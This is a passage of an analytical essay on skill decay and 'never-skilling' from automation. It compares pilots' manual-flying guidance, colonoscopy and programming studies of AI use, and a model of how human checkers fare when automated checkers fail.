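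The advice against quotas is reasonable, since the simulator tests suggest that recent practice matters but don't show how much a pilot needs. However, leaving the decision to the crew lets a pilot who is nervous about hand-flying keep putting it off. The FAA later planned a survey of 324 respondents to find out what operators had done in response to the alert.

The FAA repeated most of this advice in its 2022 circular on flightpath management, which remains active. The circular has no legal force of its own, though it lists the manoeuvres that the training rule requires. Its most useful addition is a suggestion to test pilots with harder tasks they don't expect, instead of relying on familiar exercises. One example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, with no flight director, autothrottle or help from controllers, which is close to what the Asiana crew faced. If the test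 starts only on the final approach, the examiner learns little about whether the pilot can plan and manage the descent.

The circular also moves away from Vanderburgh's three levels of automation and advises airlines not to rank combinations of automatic systems rigidly. It recommends that airlines make sure pilots on long flights with relief crews get regular time at the controls.

The FAA's definition of manual flying weakens all this advice. The agency encourages raw-data practice but also counts flying with the flight director on as manual, so an airline could report plenty of manual flying without any raw-data practice.

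### Europe's more cautious advice

EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, updates one from April 2013. Its recommendations are not mandatory, and the agency decided that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive. Some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

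EASA refers airlines to the FAA's 2022 circular but is warier of extensive hand-flying with passengers aboard. It wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise and to set out the conditions in their manuals, whereas the FAA leaves more of the decision to the captain. A written policy could reassure pilots who fear criticism for choosing to hand-fly. It could also be so restrictive that its conditions are almost never met, as at the American airline that allowed hand-flying only in "low-threat" environments.

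### Why the pilots who need practice may avoid it

In late 2025, Advani presented a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both numbers). It was prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA, who had co-chaired the 2013 working group. About 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand, and about 17% trained manual flying only in simulators. All the European airlines said they also trained it on ordinary flights, despite their regulator's caution, but a survey this small may not represent European airlines as a whole.

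Respondents also commented that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand-flying in service, that pilots avoid it for fear of showing up in flight data monitoring, and that less experienced pilots practise least. The comments don't include counts, so we can't tell from them how common each problem is. But the much larger IATA survey also found that some airlines' strict treatment of deviations led pilots to avoid hand-flying. The Australian observations of low-hour first officers are consistent with the comment about inexperienced pilots.

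These habits could reinforce each other. Inexperienced pilots hand-fly less, so they remain less accurate. When they do hand-fly, they are more likely to exceed a limit and trigger an alert, which gives them another reason to leave the autopilot on.

Suppose a well-practised pilot triggers an alert on one in 100 hand-flown approaches and a rusty pilot on one in 20. If each hand-flies ten approaches a month, the first will trigger an alert about every ten months and the second about every two. The rusty pilot can avoid most of these alerts by using the autopilot, but will then get rustier. If the airline responds by restricting hand-flying, it will probably see fewer alerts and may conclude that the policy worked.

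Nobody seems to have followed pilots long enough to confirm that this happens. Young first officers may also hand-fly less because their captains tell them to, in which case changing how airlines handle alerts would not be enough.

Flight data monitoring can also miss poor technique. At one non-European airline, a separate analysis found that 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though their landings did not necessarily count as bad. Advani described safety departments that see a run of hard landings and ask the training department to fix the problem when neither department knows the cause.

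IATA recommends that airlines use the data to find and correct weaknesses without punishing pilots. EASA wants airlines to track whether hand-flying leads to more or larger deviations and adjust their policies accordingly. Both recommendations are sensible, but pilots have to believe that the airline won't hold the deviations against them. More practice may also produce more small deviations at first, so an airline that reacts too quickly could stop the practice before it helps.

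### The case against more hand-flying

The main argument against practising manual flying on passenger flights is that it makes them harder to manage. A pilot flying by hand has less attention left for traffic, radio calls and planning, and the other pilot has more to do and watch. The pilots in IATA's survey identified bad weather, poor visibility, fatigue and traffic as the main threats.

Whether practice is worth this risk depends on how often crews have to take over unexpectedly. Suppose that pilots practise on one flight in ten, and that this reduces the share of takeovers that end in an accident from three in 100 to one in 100. With these invented numbers, the risk that practice could add before it did more harm than good is:

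| How often crews must take over | Accidents prevented per million flights | Break-even number of accidents added per million practice flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 flight in 1 million | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 flight in 10 million | 0.002 | 0.02 |

For comparison, Airbus counted 0.09 fatal accidents per million jet flights in 2025. In the first row, practice would be worthwhile even if it made a flight 20 times as dangerous. In the last row, the benefit would be cancelled out if practice made a flight about a quarter more dangerous. Nobody knows which row is most realistic, because the industry has no count of unexpected takeovers. But crews can keep the added risk low by practising in good weather and light traffic, and by turning the automation back on if they get busy.

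Simulators avoid the risk to passengers, and they are the only sensible place for airline crews to practise full stalls or false airspeed readings. They are a less complete substitute for ordinary flying. Advani calls them "very forgiving" and points out that real flights involve changing weather, other traffic, fatigue and genuine surprises. He also thinks that flying the real aircraft builds confidence that is hard to gain in a simulator. That matters if inexperienced pilots avoid practising because they lack confidence, although Gillen's pilots were confident and still got low grades.

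## Skill loss in doctors and programmers who use AI

Researchers have begun to test doctors and programmers without AI after they have used it, much as NASA tested pilots with the automation off. In the best-known medical study, experienced doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after AI came into routine use than before, but two other studies found no decline. In an experiment with programmers, those who had an AI assistant learned less about an unfamiliar tool. That experiment comes closer to testing never-skilling than the main pilot experiments do.

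### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools can analyse the video live and mark possible growths on the screen. These tools use image recognition, not generative AI, and do only one part of the doctor's job.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change to give the doctors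 time to get used to the tool.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Their results were:

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in unaided examinations fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a statistically significant drop that remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The drop could matter for patients because higher detection rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

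### Did the doctors lose skill?

The patients may have changed more than the doctors did. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The researchers adjusted only for whether a patient was 60 or over and did not know why more than a third of the patients had come in.

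The last row of the table also suggests a change in patients. If exposure to AI caused the whole decline, it left the doctors finding adenomas less often with AI than they had before they started using it. That is possible but would be surprising, because AI raised detection by about eight percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. It would be less surprising if the later patients had fewer adenomas. However, the difference between the first and last rows was not statistically significant.

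The doctors were also busier and may have looked less carefully. The study did not record how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't rule this out.

Lack of practice is a poor explanation. The doctors did almost as many unaided examinations in the second period as in the first, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when AI was on. If the doctors kept searching this way on days without AI, they would miss more through inattention, even though they still knew how to look properly.

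van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, offer a more favourable version of this explanation. They argue that doctors with a reliable detection tool may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure these other parts of the job.

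The number of adenomas found per examination in the study fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This is a drop of about a fifth, similar to the drop in the main measure, but it just missed significance (p = 0.071). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, go too far when they repeat the objection that the drop was not significant, which they find hard to square with a real loss of skill. A better objection is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although there were only about 90 of these in total.

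About two-thirds of the decline came from five of the 19 doctors, the women in the group. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. A group with an unusually high rate will often do worse the next time because some of its success was luck. This could explain why the decline was concentrated in a few doctors, but not why the average for all 19 fell.

In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, three of the original researchers said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question. They compared their result with Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding about pilots. The comparison is reasonable, but the two studies have different weaknesses. The Polish researchers observed the same doctors before and after the change, but the doctors examined different patients. The pilots all flew the same approach, but they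 took the test only once.

### Two studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial went further and took the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they started, and six had done more. The researchers counted how often each group found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger:

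| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved mostly because some of those with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase.

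In Norway, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not against a smaller loss. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian measure excludes small polyps.

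Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Inattention would explain a temporary effect, but so could skill decay that practice quickly repaired. The last phase was meant to include at least 100 examinations per doctor, so its average could hide a short dip at the start.

The results for the less experienced doctors are also relevant to never-skilling. On average, they did their last-phase examinations about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and their unaided detection had hardly changed. They might have improved if they had spent that time learning without AI, but the trial had no comparison group that went without AI throughout. An earlier study found that trainees' detection rates stopped rising after an initial 300 colonoscopies, so AI may have prevented little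 improvement.

The second study with no decline is by Okumura and colleagues. According to the journal editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, they followed one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not fall after the centre introduced AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial is also wrong that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, since that study included only experienced ones.

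According to the summary line of *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a Nature news report from June, studies show that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". This is too strong for doctors. The Norwegian trial had appeared two weeks before the report, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one medical study, the Polish one.

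### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence on programmers comes from a randomised experiment, so pre-existing differences between the groups are less likely to explain the results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web.

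They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors in it. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

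People with the AI assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, which was not a significant difference. But the assistant helped people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks and four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned partly by working through these errors. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators.

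People who used the assistant in different ways got very different scores. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
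| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. So using AI did not always reduce learning. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, which suggests that learning depended on thinking about the code.

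But the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or already better at this kind of programming, so they might have scored well anyway. To show that one way of using AI preserves learning, researchers would have to assign people to it at random.

The experiment is also a limited test of never-skilling. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. They could all program already, and some failed to acquire one narrow new skill. The Air France 447 co-pilots had a similar gap, in hand-flying at high altitude. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether those who had used AI would have caught up after a few weeks of working with Trio. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, which gave them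 little reason to learn.

Newer coding tools can do whole tasks with much less user involvement than a chat assistant needs. Shen and Tamkin expect these tools to reduce learning more, but did not test them.

Comparison groups that don't use AI may become difficult to find. In the first of four preliminary trials, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A long study of workers who learn without AI would have the same problem for years.

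### Never-skilling in medical training

Medical writers have discussed never-skilling more than they have tested it. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced the term alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", in which people absorb an AI's errors. Ke and colleagues developed the idea in a 2026 Perspective in Nature Medicine. *AI In Dental Education* says they worry that students will not develop basic clinical reasoning if AI does the thinking that would have built it.

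*AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, a Perspective by Monnerat, offers an argument rather than new evidence. Monnerat describes it as a model of the risk and a research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence from trainees is lacking. The Polish study can't fill this gap because its doctors had learned their skills long before AI arrived.

A JMIR news feature describes never-skilling, one of three processes that the team proposes, in which AI supplies the answers and students never learn to find them. The argument that this happens rests partly on research showing that guidance can help beginners but hinder experienced people. Taken alone, that research would favour giving beginners more help from AI, so the case for never-skilling depends on the difference between guiding students and answering for them.

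Experiments outside medicine give this distinction some support. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial of about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised communicating with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The review cautions that such trials assigned people different tools and did not directly establish that thinking harder caused the benefit.

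In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They outperformed a comparison group in three tests without the guidance, including on six key measures in the last test. The AI guided the trainees, but they made every stitch themselves. Pilots who follow a flight director also move the controls themselves, but researchers have not tested whether beginners who learn with a flight director can later fly without one.

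*Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 paper that applies lessons from aviation to medicine, suggests that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical skills. This is a sensible precaution, but aviation can't show whether it is necessary, because pilots already learn basic skills before they use automation.

### Which hypothesis each study tests

The studies bear on skill decay and never-skilling as follows:

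| Study | Hypothesis | Result without AI | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Skill decay | Worse | Patients and workload changed |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Skill decay | No significant change | Could miss a small or brief loss |
| Okumura and colleagues | Skill decay | No decline | One centre, with AI developers on the team |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | Never-skilling, in part | No significant change | No group that learned without AI |
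| Shen and Tamkin | Never-skilling, for one narrow skill | Worse | Mostly experienced programmers, tested once |
| Mathematics trial | Never-skilling, for school topics | Worse | Students, not professionals |
| Surgical study | Never-skilling | Better | AI guided the trainees but did not do the task |

None of these studies tests generational deskilling. A useful next study would randomly assign new doctors to learn colonoscopy with or without AI, then test both groups without AI after several hundred examinations and again a year later. If the group that learned with AI did worse at first but caught up with practice, AI would have delayed their learning rather than permanently kept them from acquiring the skill.

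## Predictions for people who supervise generative AI

The pilot studies support four predictions about experienced professionals who start supervising generative AI in work they used to do themselves. They don't support confident predictions about people who enter a profession after AI has taken over its basic tasks, because all the pilots studied had first learned to fly by hand. The analogy is loose even for experienced people, because pilots are tested repeatedly and cockpit automation often signals that it has failed, while generative AI can be wrong without warning.

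### Experienced supervisors

The predictions are useful only if some result could prove them wrong:

| Prediction | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People stay fluent but lose track of the work and get worse at diagnosing faults | Test the same people without AI, before and after two years of supervising it | Fluency declines as much as diagnosis |
| Recent unaided practice matters more than years of experience | Assign colleagues different amounts of unaided work, then test them | Veterans do equally well however little they practise |
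| People overrate what they retain | Ask them to forecast their score on an unaided test | Forecasts are right on average |
| Average results improve, but results in rare failures get worse | Plant rare errors in the AI's output and give the same cases to people without AI | People with AI do as well as the others on the planted cases |

For a programmer, fluency might mean writing a familiar function from memory. Keeping track means knowing which parts of a program depend on each other, and diagnosis means working out why the program gives a wrong answer. The first prediction follows from NASA's test, in which pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skill but made worse mistakes in navigation and fault-finding. This split may be less clear in office work. Writing code or contracts does not give the constant feedback that hand-flying does, so fluency may fade faster than it did in the cockpit.

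Early reports from programmers fit the prediction but don't establish a loss of skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on developers who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. The developers became "cognitively distant" from the code and had trouble fixing even simple problems, but this may be because they hadn't followed what the agent did. To check, researchers could give such developers an unfamiliar program and enough time to read it. If they could still find the faults, their earlier trouble came from losing touch with the work rather than from a loss of skill.

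A test taken immediately after people lose the AI can also exaggerate how much skill they have lost. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had AI help and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who never had it. The sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget arithmetic, so lower effort is a more likely explanation.

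The second prediction relies mainly on *Flying the Needles*, which tested pilots whose routes largely determined how much they practised. Programmers and lawyers can often choose when to work without AI, and those who choose to may already be the most skilled, so a fair test has to assign practice instead of leaving it to choice. The practice should also include feedback, since the students who always planned flights by hand still got worse when nobody corrected them. The Polish colonoscopy study is a possible counterexample, because detection fell even though the doctors practised without AI almost as much as before.

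On the third, Gillen's pilots were confident about manoeuvres they then flew below the licensing standard, though most also agreed that their skills had declined. Supervisors of AI may likewise admit to being rusty in general while believing they could still do any particular task. In an experiment in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people who used a language model on logic problems scored about three points above a standard baseline but overestimated their scores by about four. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns overconfidence about work done with AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) provides closer evidence, as 27% of participants reported getting better at detecting misinformation although their measured performance declined.

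### Better averages and worse failures

Researchers call the fourth prediction the "lumberjack effect", because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improved routine results and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed.

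Few of those experiments involved professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the effect among expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator, and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues objected that the study did not test a failure of the automation. The operators had to deal with a faulty valve in the plant, while the computer system that guided them through their procedures kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance for comparison. The objection is sound, but it means the effect has not been well tested among professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

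*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) shows that the prediction could come true without any loss of skill. Participants gave a first answer alone and a final answer after seeing an AI's advice, which the researchers later made worse. Before the change, participants' final answer was a good move about 70% of the time. In the next five trials this fell to 21%, and in the five after that it recovered only to 33%. Their unaided first answers hardly changed, so they knew as much as before and did worse because they followed bad advice. A test of the prediction should therefore record people's answers before they see the AI's.

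However, bad advice doesn't always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received difficult questions along with an AI's two most likely answers. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they averaged about 5 points better than people without help, but the difference was not significant.

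### People who never did the work

None of these predictions applies to new programmers or doctors who have always had AI. Casner and colleagues tested only what well-trained pilots had retained, and aviation has no cohort that skipped manual work, so we can't use it to predict how such a cohort would perform.

The main disagreement is about whether people can supervise work they cannot do. Bainbridge argued that operators build a working knowledge of a process by controlling it and seeing the results, which implies that people can't supervise work they cannot do themselves. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, think professionals can develop a different expertise, in directing AI and judging its output. A restaurant critic, for example, can recognise a bad meal without being able to cook a good one. But critics learn to judge food by eating many meals,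 and Rousse and Scapini worry that AI will eliminate the junior jobs in which professionals learn to judge work. They suggest apprenticeships in which a mentor decides how novices use AI. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether such apprentices become good supervisors.

Studies of students are better evidence here than studies of pilots. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several, including a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students followed for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose, but their closed-book exam scores fell and they later did worse in entrance exams. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed in other ways. Another study in the review found that AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards.

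Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They suggest that generative AI could be different because it composes the whole answer, while a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate. Shen and Tamkin's experiment fits this distinction, since programmers who only asked the AI about concepts learned more than those who had it write everything.

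*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses a promising design for studying entrants. It compares several years of people's online practice records, from a period when they could use AI, with their performance in an evaluation that prohibited it. This covers far more learning than a laboratory session can. However, people chose how to practise, so those who were already weaker learners may have relied on AI more.

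### Where the analogy with pilots is weak

Airline pilots have licences, regular checks and realistic simulators, and an examiner can measure whether they held the right speed. Someone who supervises a language model may have none of these. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a long document or a piece of code often can't be checked against a single correct version. A profession that can't agree on the right answer will find it hard to tell whether its members are getting worse. Even in medicine, where many cases have a right answer, hospitals rarely test doctors again after their specialty exams.

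Cockpit automation also does a narrow job within known limits. *Flight rules for clinical AI* gives the example of automatic landing systems, which pilots may not use above a maximum crosswind. An alarm sounds when an autopilot disconnects, but a language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and its explanation may not reflect valid reasoning.

Ordinary autopilot failures are therefore a poor guide to supervising generative AI. The closest parallel is NASA's test with the alerts disabled, in which most pilots followed a faulty altimeter too far. Those pilots could check a second altimeter, but a manager reading an AI's summary of 200 documents has no comparable check unless someone reads the documents.

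Most knowledge work, however, leaves time to check. The Air France 447 crew had less than four and a half minutes, while a lawyer can usually come back to a contract the next day. This should make lost skill less dangerous, since a rusty professional can look things up or ask a colleague. But people with time to check still miss a lot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The extra time also disappears if the AI produces work faster than anyone can read it, as Mitchell and colleagues say agents do. Users may stop paying attention to what they approve if an agent repeatedly asks for permission.

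Generative AI's frequent mistakes might keep supervisors in better practice than a reliable autopilot keeps pilots. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people looking for targets in images. As targets became more common, people missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. In one condition, where only 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. By analogy, a supervisor who finds a mistake every hour should be more alert than one who finds one every month. But a supervisor can be alert without being skilled. For example, a programmer who spots a bug and asks the AI to fix it gets practice at noticing errors, but little at diagnosing them.

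Better AI will reduce this practice, but it may also reduce the need for supervision, just as better automation can make flying safer even if pilots lose skill. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor misses 40% of them, so 20 get through. A later version makes only five errors, but the supervisor, now out of practice, misses 80% of them, so four get through. In this invented example, the loss of skill hardly matters. It would matter more if the remaining errors were the most harmful, or if the AI became unavailable and the supervisor had to do all 1,000 tasks.

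### Five recommendations for doctors

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, published in January 2026, applies aviation's experience directly. Ariel Ong and other clinicians wrote it with three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. They recommend that medicine should:

1. test clinicians' performance without AI and consider a minimum amount of unaided practice
2. teach trainees basic skills before giving them AI
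3. set minimum standards for what clinicians know about AI, including its biases and common failures
4. run regular simulations in which the AI fails, along with unannounced breaks from using it
5. make sure clinicians understand a tool well enough to know when to override it or switch it off

The first recommendation is the most useful, because without measurements nobody can tell whether doctors are losing skill. It is also practical, since the UK's diabetic eye screening programme already tests the people who grade its images. The suggested minimum for practice has less support, because even in aviation no study shows how much is enough. A hospital could start with the tests and set a minimum once it knows how quickly scores fall.

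Simulations should also transfer well to medicine, especially to image reading, where hospitals can reuse old cases with known diagnoses. EU airline pilots must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, but hours alone are a poor target because rehearsing familiar failures may not prepare people for unfamiliar ones. Hospitals would need to keep changing how the simulated AI fails. Unannounced breaks from AI are riskier with real patients, since a doctor who has become dependent on it would miss things.

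The fifth recommendation resembles Vanderburgh's rule of switching to simpler automation when confused. Both work only for people who can still do the task themselves, which is one reason for the second recommendation.

The article overstates the evidence from aviation. It describes skill decay from automation as predictable and reversible, but no study has followed the same airline pilots as they lost skills and regained them. It also applies "children of the magenta" to younger pilots, although Vanderburgh was talking to experienced ones, so the phrase is weak support for a warning about the next generation of doctors.

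### A model of better checkers and weaker people

Gan and Gan (September 2026) present an economic model of an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. It knows that skills fade, expects the checker to fail sometimes and bears the full cost of every error it misses, so any weakness in its staff doesn't come from carelessness.

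The model adds up three sources of evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker's contribution

Here d′ ("d-prime") is a standard measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct work. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of correct work, then:

share of errors caught = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Φ is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below the given value, and 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%. The baseline, which is what people could detect without special training, is 0.25. After the checker has worked without interruption for a long time, the model gives these results:

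| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checker's contribution | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Human skill the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These are outputs of a model with assumed values, not measurements of real organisations.

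Staff who work with the strongest checker end up the least skilled because it makes their skill less valuable from day to day. For staff with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill would raise the share of errors caught from 53% to 64% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strongest. That smaller gain is rarely worth paying for. When the strongest checker fails, d′² falls to 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73, and the staff catch 21.5% of errors.

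The organisation with the strongest checker is still better off over a long period, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. During interruptions alone, however, it misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. This matches the fourth prediction, but here the pattern results from a sensible decision about training, whereas the lumberjack experiments found it in how people behave when automation fails.

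An organisation could decide that such a weak reserve is unacceptable. In the model, always keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors without the checker adds about 15% to costs with the strongest checker and nothing with the other two. Staff could instead be more suspicious during an interruption. If they accepted false alarms on 20% of correct work, those who had used the strongest checker would catch 50.6% of errors at first. Promising to retrain people after a failure is not enough by itself, because skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. If skill fades by 10% per period and training takes four periods to help, staff need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then.

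The result depends on skill and automation being substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret their output, so a better tool could justify more training. Training might also be so cheap that the organisation would continue it anyway. The model's checker is unavailable about a fifth of the time, far more than most employers would tolerate. If interruptions were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to pay for practice, but a weak reserve would also do less harm.

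A bigger limitation for generative AI is the model's assumption that everyone knows when the checker has failed. A language model may start missing a certain kind of error without any sign that it has. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in verified work, then scoring the staff with the checker, the staff without it and the checker alone. The last score could reveal a silent failure. They also want employers to adopt three elements of the rules for nuclear reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervision for anyone returning after too little practice.

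They propose testing whether better checkers weaken people's skills by giving a tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing everyone without it. The tests would have to be large. One with 100 errors and 100 correct items could distinguish a strong team from a weak one but would not reliably detect the skill lost in a single period. If people's unaided scores held steady although they practised less, the model's assumption about skill loss would be wrong for that kind of work.
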